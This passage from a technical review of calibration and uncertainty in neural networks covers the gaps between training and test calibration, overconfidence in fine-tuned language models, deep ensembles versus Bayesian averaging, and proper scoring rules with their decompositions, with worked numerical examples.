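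They also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 pictures. Across these networks, final ECE increased nearly linearly with final test error.

This led them to propose an upper limit on the calibration gap:

$$\big|\,\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\,\big| \;\le\; \big|\,\text{Error}_{\text{test}} - \text{Error}_{\text{train}}\,\big|$$

If this is right, a network that is calibrated on its training data, and about as accurate on new data as on the training data, must also be well calibrated on new data. The limit held throughout training for six kinds of network, including ResNets, vision transformers and the older AlexNet. It also held on a ten-class task with 25,000 training images.

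At the end of training, training error and training ECE are both close to zero, so the proposed limit only requires test ECE to be no larger than test error. Any overconfident network meets this requirement because confidence can't exceed 100%.

Earlier in training, the limit is an observation without a proof, and a hypothetical network could break it. Suppose a network gives half its answers 99% confidence and the other half 81%. On the training data, each half is exactly as accurate as its confidence, so overall accuracy is 90% and ECE is zero. On new data, both halves are 90% accurate. Overall accuracy is unchanged, so the error gap is zero, but the calibration gap is nine percentage points. Carrell and colleagues accept that their claim is not universally true. They state it for "most supervised learning settings" and leave the exact scope to future work. They trained all their networks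 on small synthetic images with log loss, without pretraining or data augmentation (randomly altering training images to add variety).

### Different training algorithms

Morosini and colleagues provide newer figures for real photographs. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, three times with each of four algorithms. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, and AdamW is a variant of Adam. Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally, and SAM steers training toward weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly.

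| Algorithm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 75.2% | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 80.7% | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| Muon | 99.5% | 80.3% | 0.003 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 85.0% | 0.006 | 0.020 |

The calibration gap is smaller than the error gap in every row, as Carrell and colleagues would predict. For SGD, the calibration gap is 8.1 percentage points and the error gap is 24.8. For SAM, they are 1.4 and 15.0. The error gap is therefore a loose upper limit on the calibration gap here, and is of little use for predicting which algorithm will give the best calibrated network.

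Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's severe overconfidence on test data to the unusually large margins it produces on training images. However, SGD had a higher test ECE than Muon in this experiment, though the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Muon was the extreme case in their experiments with a smaller network, but in the ResNet, three of the four algorithms had a large gap between training and test calibration.

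The test figures in the table come from the training step with the best validation result. Performance on held-out data got worse after that step, so the networks were probably more overconfident by the end of training.

A second set of runs used the log loss plus two penalties that discourage the network's predictions and margins from changing when an image changes slightly. Test ECE fell with all four algorithms, from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon but only from 0.020 to 0.017 with SAM. Training ECE rose with all four, so choosing between the two losses by training ECE would have meant choosing the one with higher test ECE in every case.

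Focal loss did less well in the same experiments than in the 2020 results. It lowered test ECE with SGD, AdamW and Muon, but raised ECE from 0.020 to 0.089 with SAM. SAM had already produced the least overconfident network, so focal loss may have pushed its confidence too low.

Good calibration on the training data also depends on the loss. Morosini and colleagues used squared error to train some networks towards a logit of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. With ten classes, a network that meets these targets exactly classifies every training image correctly, but its confidence is only $e/(e+9)$, or 23%, so it is underconfident by 77 percentage points. Log loss has no finite target for the logits, so its training ECE goes to zero as the margins grow.

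### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised data set. They often go through that data set several times, so fine-tuning resembles the run with repeated pictures more than the one with fresh pictures.

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They compared the model after three and ten epochs on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems.

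Accuracy hardly changed, from 75.6% after three epochs to 76.4% after ten, but perplexity on the test set rose 4.52-fold. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average log loss per token (a word or word fragment), so the average log loss rose by about 1.5. The 2017 ResNet's test loss also rose steeply without a drop in accuracy.

The same thing happened on HumanEval, a programming test, where perplexity rose from 1.82 to 4.08 between the second and tenth epochs while accuracy went from 47.0% to 50.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, perplexity rose from 4.51 to 40.53 and accuracy from 21.6% to 25.0%. The GPQA result is weaker evidence that accuracy held up, because guessing among four options would also give 25%.

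Lower learning rates delayed the rise in perplexity but did not prevent it. With a learning rate ten times smaller, perplexity on GSM8K was still fairly low after 10 epochs but reached 16 after 20, while accuracy stayed above 70%. Among three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, the larger versions started with lower test perplexity, but it then rose faster.

A model can have high perplexity without being confident in wrong answers. Ruan and colleagues calculate perplexity from a single reference solution, but most maths problems have several valid ones. Suppose a £50 coat is reduced by 20%. The reference solution might calculate 20% of 50 and subtract the result, 10, to get £40. A model that almost always multiplies 50 by 80% would give that solution a very low probability and still get the right answer. The rise in perplexity therefore shows that the model gives less probability to the reference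 solutions, but some of that probability may have moved to other correct ones.

ECE is more direct evidence because it compares confidence with whether the final answer is right. It rose from 0.145 after three epochs to 0.204 after ten, by which time most of the model's answers had a confidence above 90%. But this confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the generated solution, not the probability that its answer is correct. A model that always phrases its working the same way will have higher token probabilities than one that varies its wording, even if both are equally likely to reach the right answer. The model's solutions did become less varied with training, and its score on a measure of distinct word sequences fell from 47.7 to 37.7. Some of the increase in ECE may therefore come from more uniform wording.

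Ruan and colleagues also found that when to stop training depends on which metric the developer uses. Validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2, while validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 model was more accurate on two maths tests similar to the training data (53.0% against 51.7%), but the epoch 2 model was more accurate on six less similar tests (70.6% against 67.9%). Ruan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for one to four epochs, or choosing the model with the best validation accuracy among those whose validation perplexity is within a set range.

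### Networks that are well calibrated or underconfident

Many pretrained networks don't fit this pattern of overconfidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Desai and Durrett, who found that two pretrained language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, were well calibrated after fine-tuning. The survey still describes miscalibration as significant and usually toward overconfidence.

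*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) is the largest challenge to the 2017 findings. It compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several of the newest families at the time, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied, so higher accuracy doesn't have to come with worse calibration.

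Most of these networks had learned from very large image collections before training on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues tested whether this explained their good calibration by pretraining one network from BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More data made the BiT networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. The researchers suspect that network design matters more, though they do not isolate which part of it is responsible.

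They also varied the length of pretraining while keeping the number of images fixed. Networks that trained for longer were more accurate but worse calibrated. This comparison bears most directly on the effect of further training, and its result agrees with the 2017 and 2020 experiments. The comparison between families only shows that some designs are better calibrated to begin with.

Minderer and colleagues argue that the loss of calibration is often worth accepting. They considered a classifier that can decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence is low. One BiT network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another, and an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate network incurred a smaller total penalty as long as the classifiers declined no more than 70% of the images. However, this calculation fixes the share of images each network declines, so only the order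 of the confidences matters. A network that was overconfident by the same amount everywhere would incur no extra penalty. That overconfidence would be a problem for the office that checks every email below 99% confidence, because its threshold depends on the actual probabilities.

Some later image networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet. The newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which would put its average confidence at about 77%. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so most of its calibration error was general underconfidence that a single number could correct.

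Hekler and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the underconfidence. They say that network design, the size and variety of the pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation (methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) may contribute, and that separating these factors would require many large training runs. Augmentation could plausibly cause underconfidence because cropping, distorting or blending training images makes them harder to classify than the unaltered test images. A network that learns suitable confidence for the altered images would then be too cautious on the test images.

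Underconfidence also complicates the argument based on generalisation gaps. A network that is underconfident on new images is probably underconfident on its unaltered training images too, since its accuracy on those is usually at least as high. Its training ECE would then not be close to zero, so a small gap between training and test error would not guarantee good calibration.

On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern when they fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer on four medical data sets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. On all four, the two networks that rely on sliding filters, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

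## What does minimising training loss leave out?

Some of the networks in these experiments were well calibrated on new images, so training does not always make a model overconfident. But even accurate probabilities don't show how well the training data support them. Empirical risk minimisation picks the model with the lowest average training loss and discards the rest, including models that fit the data almost as well. The chosen model's output doesn't show whether those models would have given very different probabilities for a new input.

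Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate but be very uncertain about it for lack of data. Each forecast is a single number, which expresses aleatoric uncertainty about the rain but not epistemic uncertainty about the number. They say that training likewise gives standard neural networks probabilities, but no information about how much to trust them.

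### Three predictors and the gaps between them

Suppose a hospital uses only body temperature to estimate a patient's risk of having a serious infection. Infection can cause either a fever or an unusually low temperature, so the true risk is high at both extremes. The hospital fits a logistic regression to data from 200 patients, but this model can only produce a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls with temperature.

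Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three predictors in a problem like this one:

- The best possible predictor, $f^*$, gives the true risk at every temperature. Some uncertainty remains even then, because a patient with a true risk of 30% may or may not have an infection. This uncertainty is aleatoric.
- The best predictor in the model class, $h^*$, is the logistic curve with the lowest expected loss over all patients. It differs from $f^*$ because no logistic curve is high at both ends. Uncertainty about this gap is called model uncertainty, and more patients would not close the gap.
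- The learned predictor, $\hat{h}$, is the curve that fits the 200 patients best. Another 200 patients would have given a different curve. Uncertainty about the gap between $\hat{h}$ and $h^*$ is called approximation uncertainty, and it shrinks as the hospital adds patients.

Model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty are both epistemic. A large neural network can represent almost any curve, so its model uncertainty is close to zero, but its approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data are sparse. Adding a blood test to the inputs would reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because the test helps tell infected patients from healthy ones, but it would increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

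On a given input, the two epistemic gaps raise the model's expected loss above that of $f^*$, and the difference is the model's regret. If a patient's true risk is 70% and the model gives 90%, its expected log loss is 0.765. The lowest possible expected loss is 0.611, so the regret is 0.154. The model might give the same output for a second patient whose true risk is 90%, and the regret would then be zero.

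### Seven heads in ten tosses

A coin is the simplest case, because every toss is evidence about the same unknown probability of heads, $p$. The average log loss is the same function of $p$ whether 7 of 10 tosses land heads or 700 of 1,000. In both cases it is lowest at $p = 0.7$, as it was for the ten identical photographs with seven "cat" labels. Nothing calculated from the average training loss can therefore show whether the coin was tossed 10 times or 1,000.

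Bayesian inference keeps every value of $p$ and weights each one by how well it explains the tosses. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about $p$ before the first toss. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayesian inference then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed tosses at each $p$ and rescales the result so that the total is 1. This gives the posterior, which describes what is known about $p$ after the tosses.

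| Heads | ERM | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.0145 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

After 10 tosses the coin could easily be fair, and after 1,000 it almost certainly isn't. ERM gives 0.7 in both cases.

The last row shows that ERM can also give a poor probability. After three heads in three tosses, the training loss is lowest at $p = 1$, which rules out tails altogether. If the next toss lands tails, the log loss is infinite. Bayesian averaging instead predicts with every value of $p$ and weights each prediction by the posterior. The posterior density here is $4p^3$, so the probability of heads on the next toss is

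$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 4p^3 \, dp = \frac{4}{5}$$

With this forecast, tails would cost 1.61.

The average alone doesn't show ignorance, as with the 50% for the Swahili word. A uniform distribution over $p$ and certainty that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 50%, and only the spread of the posterior distinguishes them. The spread matters to anyone who can decline a bet on the next toss or toss the coin a few more times before betting. Someone who has to bet immediately doesn't need it, and Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with a single probability.

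Classical statistics can also recover the spread, using the curvature of the total training loss rather than the average. The total loss for 1,000 tosses curves 100 times as sharply around 0.7 as the total loss for 10. The usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives standard deviations of 0.0145 for 1,000 tosses and 0.145 for 10, close to the Bayesian ones. Recovering the spread this way is much harder for a neural network. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) explains that the standard theory behind such formulas breaks down because a network's training loss is far from a simple bowl shape.

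### Training a model to output its own uncertainty

A more direct idea is to have the network output a distribution $Q$ over probabilities instead of a single probability. For the coin, $Q$ should be wide after 10 tosses and narrow after 1,000. Several research groups have trained networks this way by minimising the loss averaged over $Q$.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that this loss always favours a distribution with no width at all. Suppose $Q$ puts half its weight on 0.6 and half on 0.8. If the coin lands heads, the average log loss is 0.367, whereas putting all the weight on 0.7 would cost 0.357. If it lands tails, the losses are 1.263 and 1.204. Spreading the weight costs more whichever way the coin lands. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any loss $\ell$ that is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards:

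$$\ell(\bar{p}, y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\big[\ell(p, y)\big]$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the probabilities in $Q$. Replacing $Q$ with $\bar{p}$ never increases the loss, and nearly always reduces log loss. The training loss is therefore lowest when all the weight is on 0.7, whether there were 10 tosses or 1,000.

Developers can prevent this collapse by adding a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for moving away from a uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends heavily on $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses and measured the width of the best $Q$ on a scale from 0, for a single point, to 9.97, for a uniform distribution. After 10 tosses of a fair coin, the width was 0 with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 7.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 9.96 with $\lambda = 10$. With the two larger penalties, the width shrank as tosses were added, but after 100,000 tosses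 it was still 1.6 and 4.9, respectively.

The widths were also almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. After 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$, they were 4.87 for the fair coin and 4.85 for the biased one. A Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior would be less than half as wide for the biased coin, because the same number of tosses gives a more precise estimate of a very biased coin's probability.

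Changing the loss doesn't seem to solve this problem. Ordinary forecasts have proper scoring rules, such as log loss, which reward honest reports. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for an equivalent for distributions over probabilities, a loss $L(\hat{Q}, y)$ under which someone whose belief about the coin is $Q$ minimises their expected loss by reporting $\hat{Q} = Q$. They conclude that there seems to be no useful one.

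A short calculation shows why. Under the belief $Q$, the expected loss of a report $\hat{Q}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[L(\hat{Q}, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar{p}}\big[L(\hat{Q}, y)\big]$$

The right-hand side depends on the belief only through its average, $\bar{p}$. Being certain that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about its bias both give an average probability of heads of 50%, so every report has the same expected loss under either belief. No loss can therefore have one uniquely best report for the first belief and a different one for the second.

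The main theorem in the 2023 work is slightly stronger than this and, as stated, goes too far. With two classes, a loss could be the squared distance between the report's average probability and the outcome. This loss meets the theorem's first condition, yet an honest report minimises its expected value. Every other report with the same average also minimises it, so the loss gives no reason to report the right spread.

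Bengs and colleagues argue that a model can't learn a distribution over probabilities by minimising a loss, because this would require a sample of probabilities and training data contain only outcomes. A coin, for example, has one fixed probability of heads, so no such sample could exist. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences how high the model's uncertainty estimate is.

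### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network applies the coin calculation to a network's weights. It starts with a prior over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior, and averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by that posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so developers use approximations.

Deep ensembles are a simpler alternative. A developer trains the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights and usually with the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities.

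Jensen's inequality, which caused the collapse to a single point, also ensures that averaging networks' predictions gives a log loss no higher than their average log loss. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%. Their log losses are 0.01 and 4.61, an average of 2.31. An ensemble that averages their predictions gives the true class 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) explain in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term that grows with their disagreement. If all the members make the same confident mistake, averaging does not help.

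The members' disagreement can also serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The usual measure relies on entropy, which for a distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With $M$ members,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{the difference}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

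Suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the epistemic part is the difference, 0.368. If both networks had given 50% for each, the entropy of the average would still be 0.693, but the epistemic part would be zero.

The meaning of the networks' disagreement also depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that if the developer will pick one network to use, the disagreement adds to the expected loss as uncertainty about which to pick. If the developer instead uses the average as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy.

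### Ensembles on held-out data

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on the CIFAR-10 test set, using an 18-layer ResNet and five repeats. The deep ensemble had four members. Monte Carlo dropout made four predictions with one trained network, switching off a random tenth of the units in some layers each time. BatchEnsemble also had four members, but they shared most of their weights and differed only by small learned adjustments. The disagreement column gives the epistemic part of the entropy.

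| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

The deep ensemble made fewer errors than the single network and cut the calibration error (ECE) by about four-fifths. As expected from the decomposition, methods whose members disagreed more had lower log loss and ECE, while BatchEnsemble's nearly identical members gained almost nothing. Training the deep ensemble took 75 minutes, compared with 15 for the single network. On heavily corrupted versions of the test images, the ensemble's ECE was 0.206, lower than the single network's 0.323 but still very high.

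The comparison left out the baseline of a single network with temperature scaling, which would probably have closed part of the gap. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated.

Calibrating each network in an ensemble before averaging their predictions can leave the ensemble underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree and usually raises accuracy. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested ensembles on image, graph, table and text tasks, and found clear benefits from choosing the temperature and stopping point based on the whole ensemble's validation performance instead of each network's.

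Ensembles help much less in some other settings. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that pass information along the links in data such as molecules and road maps. In earlier work on images, ensembles typically gave the true test outcomes about 20% more probability than a single network did. On the paper's graph classification tasks, the improvement was below 1%.

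In one task, the networks predicted traffic speeds at points on a road network. A single network had a log loss of 2.51 and an ensemble of five had 2.39. A forecast that gave every point the same Gaussian distribution, fitted to the training speeds, had a loss of only 1.37. The networks predicted the speeds more accurately than this constant forecast, but their variances were far too small. Vieira and colleagues found that graph networks trained from different starting weights converge to very similar predictions, and link this to how these networks smooth values across neighbouring points.

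### When disagreement does not measure ignorance

Members of an ensemble can agree even when the data leave the answer uncertain. Suppose ten copies of a program each estimate the coin's probability of heads by gradient descent, using the same 10 tosses but different starting guesses. All ten arrive at 0.7, so their disagreement is zero, but the posterior standard deviation is still 0.131.

Huang and colleagues split approximation uncertainty into two sources. Data variability is how much the learned model would change with a different training set, and procedural variability is how much it would change with different starting weights or a different order of examples. They show that averaging $M$ networks divides the procedural variance by $M$ and leaves the data variance unchanged. Their proof assumes that the average error from the training procedure is the same for every training set,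 an assumption they later called too restrictive.

Training each copy on a random resample of the 10 tosses would restore the missing spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.145. However, Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that resampling often harms deep networks, because each network then trains on fewer distinct examples.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a sharper test of ensembles. Its construction can be pictured as a building with two rooms and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. In room 0, the light comes on at random half the time, regardless of the switch. In room 1, the light matches the switch 90% of the time. All the training data come from room 0, and the task is to predict the light in room 1.

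The right probability that the light is on in room 1 is 50%. Someone who knew the switch's position would give 90% or 10%, so the total uncertainty of 0.693 again splits into 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. A million more observations in room 0 would not reduce the epistemic part, because they carry no information about the switch. Ten observations in room 1 would reduce it to below 0.006 on average.

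An ideal ensemble for this problem would have half its members predict 90% and half predict 10%, which would give the correct epistemic estimate of 0.368. The paper proves that the estimate instead goes to zero under one form of training, in which a network trains on many simulated buildings, each with its own switch setting, and learns to turn any set of observations into a prediction. If the observations come only from room 0, the prediction for room 1 with the lowest expected loss is 50%. As training improves, every member converges to 50% and their disagreement disappears.

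In the experiment, ensembles of eight small networks gave an epistemic estimate of 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. The true value was 0.368 throughout. The early estimate came from the random starting weights, so it wasn't even partly right. These networks would also pass any test of calibration, because 50% is the correct probability given the data.

This proof covers networks trained across many data sets, but most ensembles are trained on one. A second proof covers that case for linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit the examples exactly. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Training fits $w_1$ but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ has no effect on the training loss. At a new input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, each member's prediction is the random initial value of its $w_2$. Halving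 the scale of the initial weights would halve the ensemble's spread there, even with the same data.

Let $\alpha$ be the standard deviation of the starting weights and $\tau$ the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior over the true weights. The ensemble's variance at any input is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the Bayesian posterior variance. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the ensemble understates the variance by a factor of 100. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the ensemble variance matched the predicted value with a median error of 1.9%.

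The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ in this second result is the same at every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and a single correction would fix the scale. This doesn't hold for all models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studied models that learn only how to weight a large set of fixed random features. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the spread of the ensemble is a justified measure of uncertainty. With more realistic features, the spread differed substantially from the Bayesian variance, and by different amounts at different inputs.

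Practical ensembles fall between the cases covered by the two proofs, because developers train them for a limited time and tune the starting scale. Disagreement among an ensemble's members may still be useful, but its size depends on those choices as well as on the data.

### When a single predictor is enough

Minimising training loss can still give good probabilities. Bengs and colleagues themselves treat it as well known that ERM with a proper scoring rule can train accurate probabilistic predictors. The early-stopping theorem for logistic regression gives one set of conditions under which the learned probabilities approach the true ones, even with more weights than examples.

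Regularisation can also reproduce the Bayesian average. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, and a developer adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data. The log loss becomes $-4\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 4/5$, the same answer as Bayesian averaging with a uniform prior. The imaginary tosses have the same effect as the prior, and they matter less as real tosses accumulate. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they move the answer only from 0.7 to 0.6996.

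Even in the building with two rooms, the trained networks gave the best probability the data allowed. Someone who had to predict the light in room 1 immediately could give no better probability than 50%. That figure would mislead only someone deciding whether to look inside the room first. If the light were random, the probability would stay at 50% after a look, but here it would move towards 10% or 90%.

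## Which scores judge a probability forecast fairly?

A tester can compare a model's probabilities only with outcomes, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The usual method is to score each forecast with a formula called a scoring rule, which uses the forecast and what happened, and then average the scores over the test set. Some scoring rules that look sensible give their best scores to forecasts that exaggerate.

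### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a weather service pays its forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. If she reports 70%, her expected pay is proportional to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, it is proportional to 0.70, so she earns more on average by claiming to be certain when she isn't.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Let $q$ be the true distribution over outcomes and $p$ the forecast, and let $L(p,q)$ be the expected loss of the forecast. The rule is proper if

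$$L(q,q) \le L(p,q) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } q,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much harm an improper rule can do, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a Gaussian distribution centred on the average of five weather simulations, with a standard deviation equal to their spread multiplied by a factor $r$. The typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread only 2.13, so the spread needed widening. The best value of $r$ was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper rules, but 0.05 under an improper rule that scores a forecast by the probability density it gave to the outcome. This improper rule is the continuous version of the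 weather service's pay scheme, and tuning $r$ with it would have cut an already narrow spread by 95%.

Log loss is strictly proper. Its expected value is the sum of two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}_{\text{entropy of } q} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the forecast. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so forecasting the true probabilities is better than any other forecast. For the hospital patient with a true risk of 70% and a predicted risk of 90%, the divergence is 0.154, which equals the regret.

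The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Again, only the second part depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when $p = q$. For the same patient, the two parts are 0.21 and 0.04.

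With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes. Applied to two classes, this formula gives twice the value of the simpler one, because it counts the same squared difference once for each class, although Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write that it reduces to the simpler one. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each source used. The two-class scores below use the simpler version.

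Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. If the chance of rain is 70%, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 100% all predict rain and are right 70% of the time. A forecaster who always claims to be certain of the more likely outcome therefore gets the same expected accuracy as one who reports honest probabilities, and no forecaster can do better.

### Calibration error and refinement error

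The true probability differs from one input to the next, and a test set doesn't contain it. But the same algebra works for groups of examples. Take all the examples that received the same forecast $f$, and let $c$ be the frequency of the event among them. Within the group, the outcomes behave like draws with probability $c$, so the expected Brier score is $c(1-c) + (f-c)^2$. Averaging over the groups gives

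$$\text{Brier score} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c(1-c)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities $f$ are from the observed frequencies $c$. Refinement error measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of cases given the same forecast. It is zero if, in every group, the event either always happens or never happens. For log loss, the calibration error is the average divergence between $c$ and $f$, and the refinement error is the average entropy of $c$.

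A second form splits the refinement error further by comparing it with a forecast that always states the base rate, $\bar{c}$, which is how often the event happens overall. For the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\bar{c})^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

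The uncertainty term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model. Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2008) derived it for every strictly proper score with any finite number of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

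Calibration alone is a weak measure of a forecast's quality. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the example of two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with 10%. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. Its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that predicts the correct probability for each kind of case.

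Refinement error has two parts. The first, 0.09 here, remains even when the forecaster knows the true probability for every input. The second, 0.16 here, is grouping loss, which arises because the model gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. Calibration error and grouping loss add up to the model's average regret. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. Reducing grouping loss requires a model that distinguishes more cases, and reducing the first part of refinement error requires more informative inputs. Measuring how much of a model's refinement error is grouping loss requires the true probabilities or a good substitute for them, which an ordinary test set doesn't provide.

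Refinement error is also the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use this fact to choose when to stop training. They found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimizes neither. They recommend applying temperature scaling to each saved version of the network and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss afterwards.

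Two kinds of network were trained ten times on each of three image datasets. The method gave a lower test log loss than choosing by the ordinary validation loss, even when both final networks received temperature scaling. It also did better overall on 196 tabular datasets, but the results were noisy on the smaller ones. The method avoids the conflict between calibration and accuracy seen in the focal-loss experiments because it leaves calibration to be repaired after training.

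### The same 90% accuracy at four confidence levels

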